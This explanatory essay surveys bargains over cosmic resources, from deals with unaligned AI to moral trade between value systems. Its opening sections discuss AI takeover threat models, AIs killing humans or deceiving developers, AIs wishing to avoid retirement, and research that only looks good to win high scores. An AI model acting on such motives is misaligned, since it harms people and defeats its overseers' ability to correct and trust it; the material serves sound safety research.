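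When an AI would give up little by sparing humans, even a weak hostile preference can also decide what it does. Christiano mentions AIs that want to turn Earth itself into a giant data centre, that hate to wait, or that simply dislike people. An AI that is still weak may also kill many people to win control. Christiano's greatest worry is a contest between several AIs, because a lead of a few days could decide which of them gets most of the universe. A month's delay might then lose an AI half of everything instead of a billionth. A settlement between the AIs would remove this motive, and they would give up little by including humans in it.

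Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent. He and Soares mostly agree about how many resources an AI would give up by sparing humanity. Their disagreement, which arithmetic can't settle, is about how often minds made by machine learning would give humans themselves any weight (a *w* above zero).

### A bargain with another possible world

Insurance could give even an uncaring AI a reason to share. In Tomasik's version, the two sides must make a deal before either has won, while each still has something to lose. David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) proposes a version that could work after the AI has won.

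Suppose humanity builds a superintelligence that shares its values, and then settles a large part of the universe. Humanity could run many realistic simulations of societies that are about to build advanced AI. In some of them, an AI takes over. If it leaves the simulated humans free on their Earth and changes its own code so that it can never harm them, the simulators give it ten planets in the real universe. If it doesn't, the best it can expect is a server to run on. It has to change its code before it is clever enough to find out whether its world is a simulation.

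An AI that took over the real world couldn't tell whether it was in one of these simulations. By sparing humans, it would gain ten planets if it was in a simulation and lose one if it wasn't. For a linear AI, sparing them would be worth it whenever the chance of being in a simulation was above one in eleven.

The trade is between people in worlds where humanity succeeds and AIs in worlds where it fails. Some philosophers call this acausal trade, because the parties can't communicate or affect each other and each acts on what it expects the other to do. Matolcsi says it is a bad deal for a total utilitarian, because it means giving up ten planets in one world to save one in another. It appeals to people who want their friends' children to live and would hardly miss a few planets out of billions. A small minority of them could give up enough planets for the trade.

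Matolcsi quotes and answers Soares's objections to this kind of proposal. One is that humanity's success or failure may already be nearly certain. If success depends on 75 quantum events that each have an even chance, the worlds in which humanity fails outnumber the others by about 4 × 10²² to one, so the 10²² stars of each successful world provide only a quarter of a star for each failed one. Matolcsi replies that the outcome can't be so one-sided, and that the relevant odds may be those of 200 years ago, when much less had been decided. Soares also doubts that people could guess what an AI in another world wants. Matolcsi answers that the simulators don't have to guess, since they can observe the AI they have simulated and give it planets to use as it likes.

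The size of the reward may be a bigger problem than either Matolcsi or Soares allows. Matolcsi assumes that an AI gives up one planet by sparing humanity. But if sparing humanity delays the AI by a month, a linear AI loses a quarter of a galaxy, which is more than 100 billion stars, and ten planets would not compensate it. The simulators would have to offer galaxies. Ten galaxies are only one part in two billion of what humanity could reach, so humanity could reward many simulated AIs. It could offer much less if Soares were even roughly right about the odds.

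An AI with limited wants would be easier to bargain with. If it cared only about its own survival, Matolcsi would ask it to hand power to a successor that shares human values. The simulators would guarantee its survival if it did, give it a 50 per cent chance of survival if it merely left humans alone, and at most a 25 per cent chance if it harmed them. Both sides would be satiable, so neither would need to lose much.

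### Deals with AI systems people already control

Developers can make an offer to an AI that is still under human control without running simulations. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) proposes that developers give AIs almost everything they want that costs little, as long as the developers don't catch the AIs undermining human control. For example, training may leave an AI wanting high scores, which a developer can grant without changing the version of the AI that people use. Other AIs may want to avoid retirement or keep a public voice, and some models have already shown signs of both wishes.

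In return, the developers would get an AI with less reason to deceive them or seize power, and more reason to admit what it wants. They might also get more careful work. An AI that wants a high score has a motive to do safety research that merely looks good, and humans often can't check safety research well. Redwood Research compares an AI's unmet wants to hunger, since almost anyone will steal to eat, and a stable society makes sure that people can eat without stealing.

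To find the right payment, developers would first offer the AI a choice between a guaranteed payment and, say, a 99 per cent chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most, and adjust the payment until the AI is indifferent. They would then pay that amount on every task where the AI appears to cooperate. If all its unintended wants are cheap to satisfy, the AI should try to take over only if its chance of success is greater than 0.99 times its confidence that the developers will keep paying.

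The value of the deal therefore depends heavily on how much the AI trusts the developers. If it is 90 per cent sure they will keep their word, it should stay loyal unless it has at least an 89 per cent chance of winning. If it is only 20 per cent sure, that threshold falls to about 20 per cent.

An AI has good reason to doubt an offer, because developers constantly test AIs in invented situations and the offer might be another test. Redwood Research therefore recommends that developers keep their promises even in experiments. When the post's author tried the procedure on the AI model Claude Opus 4.6, it mostly denied having preferences. In one of two attempts it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to the charity GiveDirectly, with $5 more for completing the task, and the author paid the $55. One-off promises are harder to test. If an AI wants the company to store a copy of it permanently, the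 company can't honestly try out different answers, because it will either keep the copy or delete it.

Satisfying those of an AI's wants that take few resources could also be a mistake. Suppose 90 per cent of its unintended motivation is a wish for high scores and 10 per cent is a wish for long-term power. Once it has its scores, most of its remaining unintended motivation is the wish for power, although it could still lose its payments if the developers caught it seeking power. Similarly, citizens who hate their government have more time to organise a rebellion when they are well fed.

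An AI with linear wants would ask for much more. By the insurance calculation, if it had a 10 per cent chance of taking over, it should accept no less than a tenth of the universe. People who want only a common-sense utopia could agree to that without losing anything they care about, but total utilitarians would lose a tenth of their maximum. An AI company could hardly promise this. It can give an AI a score or donate in the AI's name, but it doesn't own the galaxies and can't bind whoever later does.

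Legal rights might make human promises to AIs easier to enforce. Other writers have proposed giving AIs freedom, rights and legal liability so that they can pursue their aims through trade instead of subversion. Redwood Research prefers to satisfy AIs' wants when doing so is cheap, because this takes only small changes in how companies develop AI and doesn't give ambitious AIs the right to outcompete humans in the economy. It expects this approach to stop working once AIs are vastly more powerful than people. After that, humans would have to trust the AIs to keep any deal.

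## Which moral views can be satisfied cheaply, 2025

The bargains described so far all need a party that can be satisfied with the resources of a single star or planet. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill find that hardly any plausible moral views can be satisfied with so little. If they are right, people who act on a worked-out moral theory will mostly be on the resource-hungry side of the bargain.

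On the scale described earlier, extinction is 0, the best feasible future is 1, and any mostly-great future is above 0.5. The best feasible future is one that a very well-informed forecaster would expect only one possible future in 10,000 to surpass. A moral view is fussy if fewer than about one in a hundred futures would be mostly great on that view, assuming humanity survives and people try no harder than they do today to bring about whatever is best. The more of these futures are mostly great on a view, the more easygoing it is.

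A fussy moral view can take very few resources to satisfy. Suppose someone cares only that a particular cathedral stands on a particular planet. Almost no future contains it by accident, so this view is extremely fussy, but its holder could get the cathedral in a bargain by giving up almost nothing. For the division of the Milky Way, the resources needed to satisfy a view matter much more than how often luck would satisfy it.

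### Most of the resources, and nearly the best use of them

On a linear view, each region of space adds its own value regardless of what happens elsewhere. There must then be one best arrangement of matter, and the best future repeats it as often as possible. That arrangement might be a planet that flourishes for a very long time, or a computer the size of a sugar cube running a brief moment of bliss. A future is mostly great only if civilisation controls most of the reachable resources and uses them in nearly the best way.

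MacAskill and Moorhouse expect most other arrangements to be far worse than the best one. They think value per unit of resources has a fat-tailed distribution, in which a few cases far exceed the rest, as with wealth or city sizes. They quote Bertrand Russell, who said he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky, who thought a few seconds of the bliss that came with his epilepsy might be worth ten years. They also cite a survey in which more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

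This evidence is weak. They suspect both writers of exaggerating, and the survey compares moments within one human life, not different uses of a star. Their argument from uncertainty is stronger. Someone who sees a 10 per cent chance that the best use is a million times better than a typical one should expect it to be at least 100,000 times better on average, so even a sceptic about fat tails has to take them seriously.

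They also suggest that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, so that a very low score on one makes the total low. With five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average future scores about 0.03 and three quarters score below 0.034. The model assumes the factors are independent, but a society wise enough to get one right is probably more likely to get the others right too.

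A commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the essay, objected that if many factors have to go right, fixing one still leaves a nearly worthless future. In that case, the commenter argued, it would make more sense to protect the worlds in which better thinking and bargaining get most things right anyway. MacAskill agreed if there were a hundred factors, but not if there were five, and added that some efforts might improve all the factors at once.

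Bounded views can be just as particular as unbounded ones about the best use of a star, but their holders can make up for poor use by using more stars. If one star used perfectly would satisfy S, and S's society uses stars only a billionth as well as it could, S needs a billion stars, which is one part in ten trillion of those reachable.

Even for total utilitarians, the value gained from more resources might level off if they spent them on trying to create infinite value or on trades with distant civilisations, starting with the most promising options. MacAskill and Moorhouse leave this possibility open, but expect such a view to be very fussy too, since few futures would be devoted to aims this unusual.

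### A limit on the value of the whole universe

People with linear values must rank long-shot gambles on a near-best future above a guaranteed common-sense utopia, which is one reason to think that value has an upper limit. The most natural version of this view limits how good the universe as a whole can be, but MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that such a limit makes almost no practical difference.

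Suppose that the value of the universe is x/(x + k), the curve with a ceiling from the bargaining examples, where x is now all the good in the universe. Suppose also that other civilisations have a million times as much good as humanity could ever add. Humanity can then affect only a short piece of the curve, which is nearly straight. Whatever k is, half of the reachable resources would add between 50 and 50.00003 per cent of the value that all of them would add. A person who holds this view would therefore bargain for galaxies just as a total utilitarian does.

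Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, proved similar results for a range of theories that don't just add up wellbeing. One is average utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by the average wellbeing of everyone in them. Imagine ten billion people with a wellbeing of 1 each. One policy raises them all to 2, and another adds a trillion new people at 1.5. If nobody else has ever lived, average utilitarians choose the first policy, however many people the second would add. Now include 10²⁰ animals, living or dead, whose wellbeing averages 0. The second policy then raises the average about 150 times as much as the first, because the trillion new people hardly change the size of the population.

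A background population that large is realistic. By a cautious estimate, about 5 × 10²⁰ vertebrates have lived on Earth in the past 500 million years, far more than the number of humans alive today. But the future human population could be far larger. Tarsney and Thomas quote Bostrom's estimate that settled space could support at least 10³² century-long human lives, or 10⁵² simulated ones. For decisions about how to divide the galaxies, the background has to come from alien civilisations. MacAskill and Moorhouse think there are probably vast numbers of them, since the universe is much bigger than the part we can observe and may be infinite.

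The background also affects what the person wants. If there are very many aliens, an average utilitarian acts like someone who adds up wellbeing but counts a new life as an improvement only if it is better than the average alien life. If the aliens have excellent lives, adding human lives that are merely good makes the universe worse by this standard, so the person would rather leave the galaxies empty.

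The argument is much weaker for someone who is unsure whether aliens exist. Let k be one star's worth of good, and suppose that a person sees a 1 per cent chance that humanity is alone. If it is, humanity can raise the universe's value from 0 to nearly 1, and a single star gets it halfway. If aliens already have a million times what humanity could add, everything humanity does raises the value by less than a millionth. Nearly all the value this person can expect humanity to add lies in the case where humanity is alone, and one star provides about half of it. Unless the person is practically certain that aliens exist, the universe-wide limit still seems to make them a satiable party.

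### Counting only the difference humanity makes

The other way to get a satiable view is to limit the value of the difference humanity makes. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare humanity's domain to a bubble rising from the ocean floor. On a difference-making view, what happens inside the bubble matters regardless of how many other bubbles there are. The limit also has to be low, or value will still rise almost linearly with resources over everything within reach.

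Such views violate stochastic dominance, the principle that one plan is better than another if it gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching any given total, and a better chance of reaching some totals.

Suppose aliens are equally likely to have ten flourishing worlds or none. Plan A gives humanity ten flourishing worlds either way. Plan B gives humanity 21 if the aliens have none and one if they have ten.

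| | Aliens have no worlds | Aliens have ten worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A: humanity's worlds, and the total | 10, total 10 | 10, total 20 |
| Plan B: humanity's worlds, and the total | 21, total 21 | 1, total 11 |

Plan A results in either 10 or 20 flourishing worlds, with equal chances, and plan B results in either 11 or 21. Plan B is better for anyone who wants as many flourishing worlds as possible. But the two plans are equally good for someone whose view is satisfied once humanity has ten worlds, because both guarantee at least that many.

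Tarsney and Thomas describe another problem with ignoring what we can't affect. Two planners both rank outcomes by the average wellbeing of everyone who lives from the moment of choice onward. The earlier planner must create one person, who will either have wellbeing 0 and die before the later planner chooses, or have wellbeing −1 and still be alive then. The later planner creates either three people at 5 or one person at 6.

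If the earlier planner creates the person at 0, who is gone by the time the later planner chooses, the later planner picks the one person at 6, and the earlier planner's average is 3. If the earlier planner creates the miserable person, who is still there, the later planner does better with the three people at 5, and the average is 3.5 for both. So the earlier planner creates the miserable person. Both planners hold the same theory and know all the facts, yet both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5, which would have given them averages of 3.75 and 5.

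### Goods and bads, together or apart

Anyone who accepts a low limit on how much difference humanity can make must also decide how suffering counts. A joint count subtracts bads from goods, then applies the bounded value curve to the result. A separate count applies the curve to goods and bads separately, then subtracts.

MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a future that has 10 units of good and 1 of bad with a future that has 5 units of good and no bad. They don't specify a curve for converting units into value, but x/(x + 1) can serve as an example. Joint counting subtracts the bad from the good before applying the curve, which gives the mixed future 9/10, or 0.90, and the pure one 5/6, or 0.83. Separate counting applies the curve to the good and the bad before subtracting, which gives the mixed future 10/11 minus 1/2, or 0.41, while the pure one still gets 0.83. The rankings differ only because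 the goods are close to their ceiling. If it took 100 units to reach half the maximum value, the mixed future would rank higher under both methods.

If a moral view counts goods and bads separately, a civilisation that fills the reachable universe can lose half its value because of one star's worth of bads. Suppose that a common-sense utopia around one star gets at least halfway to the limit on goods, and that bads follow the same curve. If people use all 10²² stars and one star's worth of the result is bad, the goods score almost 1 and the bads subtract at least 0.5, so the future is no longer mostly great. One star out of 10²² is the same share as four millionths of a cent out of global wealth, which is about $400 trillion.

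If the penalty for bads grew more slowly, so that it took a billion stars' worth to reach half of the limit, a society with one star of flourishing and one star of torture would score almost as well as the flourishing star alone. A billion stars' worth of bads would also be only one part in ten trillion of the total, and executed threats, cruelty or careless treatment of digital minds could easily produce that much. The problem is worse if bads have no limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse find this plausible because doubling any horror makes it twice as bad.

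A commenter on the summary found separate counting implausible, partly because it is hard to say what the units are. A universe in which every life is good on balance contains no bads if the units are whole lives, but it contains a bad for every toothache if they are moments. The reply did not address the choice of units.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think joint counting probably does give an easygoing view, but they object that it allows what they call scale-tipping. Suppose a future has a million galaxies of bads and just enough galaxies of goods to cancel them, so that it is exactly as good as extinction. Under joint counting, adding one common-sense utopia around one star would make this future mostly great, which seems absurd for so small an addition.

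The same commenter suggested avoiding this by multiplying people's average wellbeing by a function of their number that levels off. Adding one more star's worth of happy people to millions of populated galaxies would then change almost nothing. The reply traced the idea to the economist Yew-Kwang Ng and agreed that it avoids scale-tipping. But the view would still be linear in practice unless it were a difference-making view, and it would probably make near-term extinction look attractive.

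Many views that limit the value of goods but not the disvalue of bads can favour extinction even when the future is very likely to go well. If the worst feasible future is 10,000 times as bad as the best is good, a one-in-10,000 chance of the worst cancels out a near-certainty of the best, and a slightly higher chance makes extinction preferable. Limiting bads as well creates other problems. If goods and bads are limited separately, then once a world is horrible enough, any amount of further horror makes it barely worse, so a small good would justify adding it. If the limit applies to their combined total, it would be worth accepting an even chance of vastly more horror in such a world for an even chance of enough good to cancel the horror already there.

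### Putting three views on one scale

Few people are certain of any of these theories. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine someone who gives equal credence to three theories: one that sets no limits on value, one that limits both goods and bads, and one that limits only goods. The numbers are illustrative, and the last column is the plain average.

| Outcome | No limits | Goods and bads limited | Only goods limited | Average |
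|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.533 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 | −3,334 |

On these averages, a common-sense utopia is mostly great, and a gamble on the best future would need more than a 53 per cent chance of success to beat it. But this result comes from setting the gap between extinction and the best future equal to 1 on every view, which the theories don't require.

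MacAskill and Moorhouse point out an odd consequence of the decision. In the 1920s astronomers began to learn that the universe is more than a billion times larger than people had thought. This made the best feasible future vastly better on the unlimited view, so on this scale any good of a fixed size, such as one happy planet, became less than a billionth as important on that view as before. Discovering that there is more to gain should not leave the people who care most about gaining it with almost no influence.

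They prefer to look for something the theories agree about. The unlimited view and the one that limits only goods both treat bads as adding up without end, so it makes sense to let them agree on how bad the worst future is. Matching the −10,000 means multiplying the whole first column by 10,000. The best future then averages 3,334 and a common-sense utopia 0.87, or about 0.00026 of the best. With the same credences, the utopia has gone from mostly great to almost worthless relative to the best future.

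The choice of scale can also reverse a decision. Suppose a cautious policy offers a 5 per cent chance of the best future, a 90 per cent chance of a common-sense utopia and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. An ambitious policy offers a 70 per cent chance of the best future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of the worst future. With the table's numbers, the cautious policy scores 0.53 and the ambitious one −333. Multiplying the first column by 10,000 changes the scores to about 167 for the cautious policy and 1,667 for the ambitious one. Another method, which gives every theory the same spread of values over a range of outcomes, scores the cautious policy slightly higher.

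MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that unlimited views should usually count for more when all the options are better than extinction. They also mention a counterargument similar to the bet between Dai's Tom and Eve. Before learning what the world is like, people with unlimited values would want to concentrate their influence in worlds where far more value is possible than in ours, which would leave them little say here.

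The choice of scale matters much less when resources can be divided. The uncertain person could set aside one star for a common-sense utopia and use all the others in the way the unlimited view ranks best. If those other stars contain nothing bad, this scores almost 1 on the unlimited view and at least 0.8 on the other two. The average is at least 0.87 of the best on the table's scale and above 0.999 after the multiplication. The scale matters most for gambles, in which the person has to risk the utopia to get the rest.

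### A limit on copies

One reason to think that value has a limit is that each additional copy of the same life adds less value. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by MacAskill based on joint work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, builds a theory on this idea. MacAskill thinks that a varied universe of excellent lives would be better than endless copies of the one best life, which a total utilitarian would probably choose.

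The draft pictures all possible kinds of experience as spots on a colour wheel. Each happy experience brightens its own spot and those nearby, but each near-copy brightens them less than the one before, and no spot can exceed a fixed maximum brightness. The value of a world is the total brightness minus a similar total for suffering. In a toy version with nine kinds of experience, a world of endless copies of one experience can't score more than 6, while a varied world can approach 9.

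The theory is bounded, but it would be hard to satisfy with few resources. MacAskill thinks that getting close to the limit would take trillions of trillions of different kinds of experience. As an illustration, each kind might need trillions of trillions of trillions of near-copies to get halfway to its maximum, which makes at least 10⁶⁰ experiences in total. The 10⁵² simulated lives in Bostrom's estimate contain about 3 × 10⁶¹ seconds, so at one experience per second, getting halfway would take about 3 per cent of the reachable resources. These figures are little more than guesses. If each kind needed a thousand times more copies, the view would be practically linear, and if each needed a thousand times fewer, 0.003 per cent would be enough.

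The theory requires variety as well as quantity. In a follow-up post answering comments on the draft, MacAskill says the theory makes a near-best future a very narrow target. Even a universe of joyful and very different human lives would miss most of the value if it left out the kinds of experience that only aliens or AIs could have.

Critics have disputed the idea that variety matters in itself. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that moving from a universe of identical best lives to a varied one makes some people worse off and nobody better off. MacAskill answered that anyone who values art or nature for its own sake accepts such trade-offs too, and that few people would spend a very long life repeating their single best moment. A reader of Forethought's newsletter argued that a varied world seems better only because the people in it benefit from more interesting company. That explains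 much of the intuition, but it doesn't obviously explain why people would reject repeating one perfect moment even if they never got bored.

Another reader pointed out that in an infinite and varied universe every kind of experience may already exist infinitely often, so nothing we do would add any value. The draft already includes a possible answer, which is to use a number system with infinitely small quantities, so that one more happy life still counts as an improvement. People could then rank their options, but the differences would be infinitely small.

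MacAskill considers suffering the greatest difficulty. If each extra copy of the same suffering also matters less than the last, then in a world that already has enough suffering, creating one barely happy experience could justify adding an enormous amount more. If it doesn't, a tiny chance of a large enough amount of suffering would outweigh a near-certain paradise.

### People with limited wants

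These arguments concern which moral theories are plausible, but the satiable party in a bargain is more often a person with limited wants, who needs no moral theory. A woman who wants ten flourishing worlds for her descendants makes no mistake by choosing plan A over plan B, because she isn't trying to improve the universe as a whole and the number of alien worlds doesn't matter to her. The objections about scale-tipping and copies don't apply to her either.

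MacAskill and Moorhouse describe in a footnote a person who thinks the future is about as good as it can get if friends and family live well and nothing abjectly bad happens elsewhere. They agree that this view is easygoing, but remark that anyone reading their essay probably doesn't hold it. They also suspect that most people's preferences don't fit a value function. That makes it harder to calculate a fair division, but someone without a value function can still accept a planetary system and be content.

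In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, an online question-and-answer session, Moorhouse describes someone who needs only their own "neck of the woods" to go well and the rest of the future to avoid what they find repugnant. Moorhouse thinks such positions are less tenable than they first appear but not doomed. People who hold them could get what they want through trade if providing it would take little by other people's standards. Moorhouse also says that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible one might still contain far more joy and freedom than humanity has ever known.

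The terms of the Milky Way division change if the first group also minds horrors elsewhere. If it counts bads separately from goods, one star's worth of suffering among the total utilitarians' 20 billion galaxies could destroy half of everything it values. It would then need a say in how the utilitarians use their territory, and an AI enforcer that inspects that territory as well as guarding the border.

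That concern also gives a resource-hungry party something to trade. If the satiable owner of 90 per cent of the resources cares what happens elsewhere, it might hand over its surplus in return for a promise that L's galaxies will contain no suffering. L would lose little by keeping the promise if it could produce what it wants nearly as efficiently without suffering. But the same concern would let L demand far more than the surplus by threatening to create suffering on purpose.

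## Which pairs of values gain much from compromise, 2025

Even if nobody makes threats, how much a compromise achieves depends on the values of the parties. MacAskill and Moorhouse take up this question in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* because they doubt that most people will ever agree on what makes a future good. People now agree about health, wealth and freedom largely because these help with almost any aim. Once technology lets people pursue their final aims directly, small differences in those aims could produce increasingly different societies, such as one designed for pleasure and another designed to satisfy wishes. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore think the most likely route to a mostly-great future is that a minority, perhaps as few as one person in a million, comes to hold the right values and trades with everyone else.

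If two parties have equal chances of winning all the resources, a party that doesn't mind what its rival would do with them expects half of its maximum value, so a deal can at most double that. A party that does mind expects less, so it may have more to gain. Pairs also differ in how close both parties can get to their maximum, scored as 1, at the same time. In the table, a satiable party needs one star. The figures for hybrid goods (uses of resources that serve two or more value systems at once) and for objections are invented and are explained below.

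| Pair | Even race, no deal | Even race, deal | Half each, no deal | Half each, deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two satiable parties | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Satiable and linear | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and almost 1 | 1 and 0.5 | 1 and up to almost 1 |
| Two linear parties with nothing in common | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Two linear parties with a hybrid good that scores 0.9 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.9 and 0.9 |
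| Satiable party that objects to the linear party's methods | 0.25 and 0.5 | 1 and 0.95 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 0.95 |
| Two linear parties that object to each other's methods | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.4 and 0.4 |

### Parties that want little

Two communities that each want one planetary system can both get everything they want, even if they share no values. The same is true of any realistic number of such parties, since dividing 10²² stars among eight billion people would give each of them more than a trillion. If N such parties with equal chances race to take everything, each has a 1/N chance of getting what it wants, while dividing the resources would satisfy all of them. If the law has already given each of them enough, they have nothing to gain from trade.

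Parties gain less from compromise when their wants level off slowly. If a party's value is logarithmic in the number of stars it controls, half of the affectable universe gives it 0.99 of the maximum value, so an agreed even split is nearly twice as good as a 50 per cent chance of controlling everything. If value rises with the square root of resources, half gives 0.71 of the maximum, and the split is only 41 per cent better than the gamble. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) also finds larger gains with logarithmic than with square-root returns under the Nash bargaining solution. In its related model, two value systems start with equal resources and each can spend some on the other's aims.

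In the bargaining calculations, a satiable and a linear party do almost as well as two satiable ones. But when each already owns half, the linear party can gain only if the satiable one chooses to give up its surplus.

### Two parties that want everything

The gains are much harder to find when both parties value resources linearly. Suppose each controls half of the resources and doesn't care about what the other makes. If each spends its half on its own favourite use, each gets 0.5, where 1 is the value it would get if all the resources went to that use. Now suppose that spending all the resources on a hybrid good would give each party *h* on the same scale. They gain from doing this only if *h* is more than 0.5, and since *h* can't be more than 1, they can at most double their value.

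MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of bliss and wisdom. Hedonists care only about pleasure. Objective-list theorists think some things are good for people whether or not they enjoy them, and might care most about wisdom. The two groups could agree to build one society whose members are very blissful and very wise.

Whether creating hybrid minds is better for both groups than splitting the galaxies depends on how much extra matter the second quality takes. Suppose a blissful mind and a wise mind each need one unit of matter, and a mind that is both needs 1 + *w*. The hybrid then scores 1/(1 + *w*) for each group. If wisdom adds a fifth to the size of a blissful brain, the hybrid scores 0.83, and both groups are much better off together. If wisdom takes a second brain as big as the first, the hybrid scores 0.5, the same as an even split.

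A hybrid that suits one party better than the other can still benefit both. Suppose it scores 0.9 for the first party and 0.3 for the second. The second would refuse to spend everything on it, but the two parties could spend 62.5 per cent of the resources on the hybrid and the rest on the second party's favourite use. Each would then get 0.56. Both parties can gain from this kind of mixture whenever the two scores add up to more than 1.

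Two parties with equal shares can each at most double their value by compromising. More generally, a party that starts with a share *p* can multiply its value by up to 1/*p*, so small minorities have the most to gain. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare them to a multi-millionaire who wants every Roman coin that bears Julius Caesar's portrait. He owns a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, but could acquire most of the coins because few of their owners care about them as much as he does.

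They expect something similar for digital minds. If most people care little about the welfare of digital minds but could improve it with few resources, a minority that does care could compensate them for doing so. Suppose the majority controls 99 per cent of resources and would lose 1 per cent of its output by giving its digital workers good lives. The minority could make up for this loss by handing over its own 1 per cent of resources. If the minority thinks good lives for those workers are 90 per cent as valuable as the best use of the same resources, its score rises from 0.01 to nearly 0.9, and the majority loses nothing.

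### Why a hundred parties can't easily share one good

With N equal parties, a hybrid that all of them like is better for each than acting alone if *h* is above 1/N, and could in principle multiply everyone's value by N. But a good that suits everyone gets harder to find as the number of parties grows. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) argues that a hundredfold gain would require one good that is nearly optimal for a hundred value systems at once, and that such a good is unlikely to exist in most cases.

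A rough model illustrates how quickly the gains run out. Suppose that adapting a good to each further value system lowers its score for everyone by 10 per cent. Two parties sharing a good would then each get 1.8 times the value they would get alone, and groups of nine or ten would do best, at about 3.9 times. If a hundred parties shared one good, each would get less than a three-hundredth of what it would get alone, so they would do better to form ten separate groups. If each adaptation lowered the score by only 1 per cent, a hundred parties sharing one good could each get about 37 times the value they would get alone.

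Even 10 per cent may be optimistic. If the best use of resources is far better than almost any other, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect on most linear views, a design halfway between two parties' very different favourites could be nearly worthless to both. Forethought's later article proposes that linear parties could also gain by funding things that many people value a little.

People with similar values may find it especially hard to compromise, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call a "narcissism of small differences". Suppose Annie and Bob both care about worship but worship different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Either Annie or Bob could agree with Claudia on a planet of forests with shrines. But Annie and Bob agree that nobody can worship both gods in a single act, so they have less to offer each other than either has to offer Claudia.

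Two total utilitarians who agree that only pleasure matters could still disagree about what pleasure is, which experiences are best, and what size and type of brain produces them most efficiently, so each might regard the other's galaxies as almost wasted. Reflection could make trade harder if it brings many people to the same general theory but leaves them with different answers to these questions.

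### What people can still swap

Linear parties can also gain without a hybrid good if they want different resources, as when Tomasik's paperclip makers swapped stars for planets. MacAskill and Moorhouse list four differences that could still support trade in a technologically mature society. Some groups may want particular kinds of resources, such as star systems with rocky planets at the right temperature for life, or especially beautiful regions of space. Some may want resources in a particular place, such as our solar system. Groups may also differ in how soon they want things and in how much risk they accept.

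Trade can produce large gains when parties value nearby and distant resources differently. *Stratified Utopia*, a 2025 essay, separates "mundane" values, which concern ordinary human life near Earth, from "exotic" values, which grow with resources wherever those resources are. In its example, the mundane party values all the nearby resources at 100 and all the distant ones at 1, and the exotic party values them the other way round. If each starts with half of both, each has 50.5 out of a possible 101. If the mundane party takes everything nearby and the exotic party takes everything distant, each has 100. Both parties value resources linearly, so trade can at most double what each has, and here it nearly does.

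Differences in patience also create gains from compromise. Someone who discounts the future by 1 per cent a year values a star that arrives in a thousand years at about 0.004 per cent of a star today. They would trade nearly all their claims on the distant future for a little more now, perhaps to help people already alive, and a patient party would gladly accept.

Even a very advanced civilisation might not know whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. Suppose a party that needs only one star owns a claim to a galaxy with an even chance of being occupied. It would gladly swap the claim for one star that is certainly free, which would double its expected value. A party that values resources linearly would get half a galaxy on average in exchange for a single star. MacAskill and Moorhouse mostly have in mind deals made before anyone has settled space widely, so the parties would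 trade contracts about resources that nobody has reached.

Investors today often trade because they disagree about the future. They might disagree less if they all had superintelligent advisers, so this reason for trade may disappear.

Forethought also concludes from the trade in risk that people with linear values may end up controlling almost everything, because people whose wants level off would sell them uncertain claims to distant galaxies in exchange for guaranteed resources near home. The sellers would have no reason to regret this. But the buyers would then have to trade mostly with one another, and people with linear values find trade hardest.

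### How many people will want everything

Few people today have linear values on a cosmic scale, and those who do tend to be unusually altruistic. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect both wealth and reflection to change this.

Most people have some wants that are quickly satisfied, such as food and comfort, and others that are satisfied slowly or never. As people get richer, they satisfy the first kind and spend the rest on the second. Someone with even a weak linear preference would therefore eventually devote almost all of an enormous fortune to it. That preference could be for the good of others, but it could just as well be for more copies of oneself, more galaxies to collect, more shrines to one's own image, or 2,000 years of bliss rather than 1,000.

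Some people might want to own more galaxy-sized works of art than a rival. Two such people can't both be satisfied, but they could agree not to compete. *Stratified Utopia* adds that people who care about status usually compete over how expensive their possessions are, not how many they have, so they may prefer scarce resources near Earth to a vast number of cheap stars.

Long reflection with the help of superintelligent AI might also persuade many more people that value keeps growing with resources. People who care as much about the far future as about the present tend to save more, so their share of wealth should grow, but this takes time, and space might be divided up before then.

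MacAskill and Moorhouse's rough guess is that if one person in N has altruistic preferences when the bargaining takes place, altruists will make up about 10 in N of the people with roughly linear preferences of any kind. This implies that about a tenth of all people will have such preferences.

Suppose a thousand people hold equal stakes. Nine hundred have satiable values, and the other hundred, including one altruist, have linear values. The satiable people take 900 stars and give up the rest of their share in return for security. The hundred linear people divide what remains, so the altruist gets 1 per cent of the universe instead of 0.1 per cent. This trade multiplies the altruist's value by ten, while trading with the other 99 linear people may add very little.

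*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that moral trade matters only under a very specific and perhaps unlikely combination of conditions: some people hold correct moral views, others don't, and the first group has significant power. But the first two conditions fail only if everyone is right or no one is. The third seems less demanding than the objection suggests, since even a small minority can gain a great deal if others give up little to provide what it wants. The objection also applies only to judgments of the future by the correct moral standard, since the parties gain by their own standards whether or not anyone is right.

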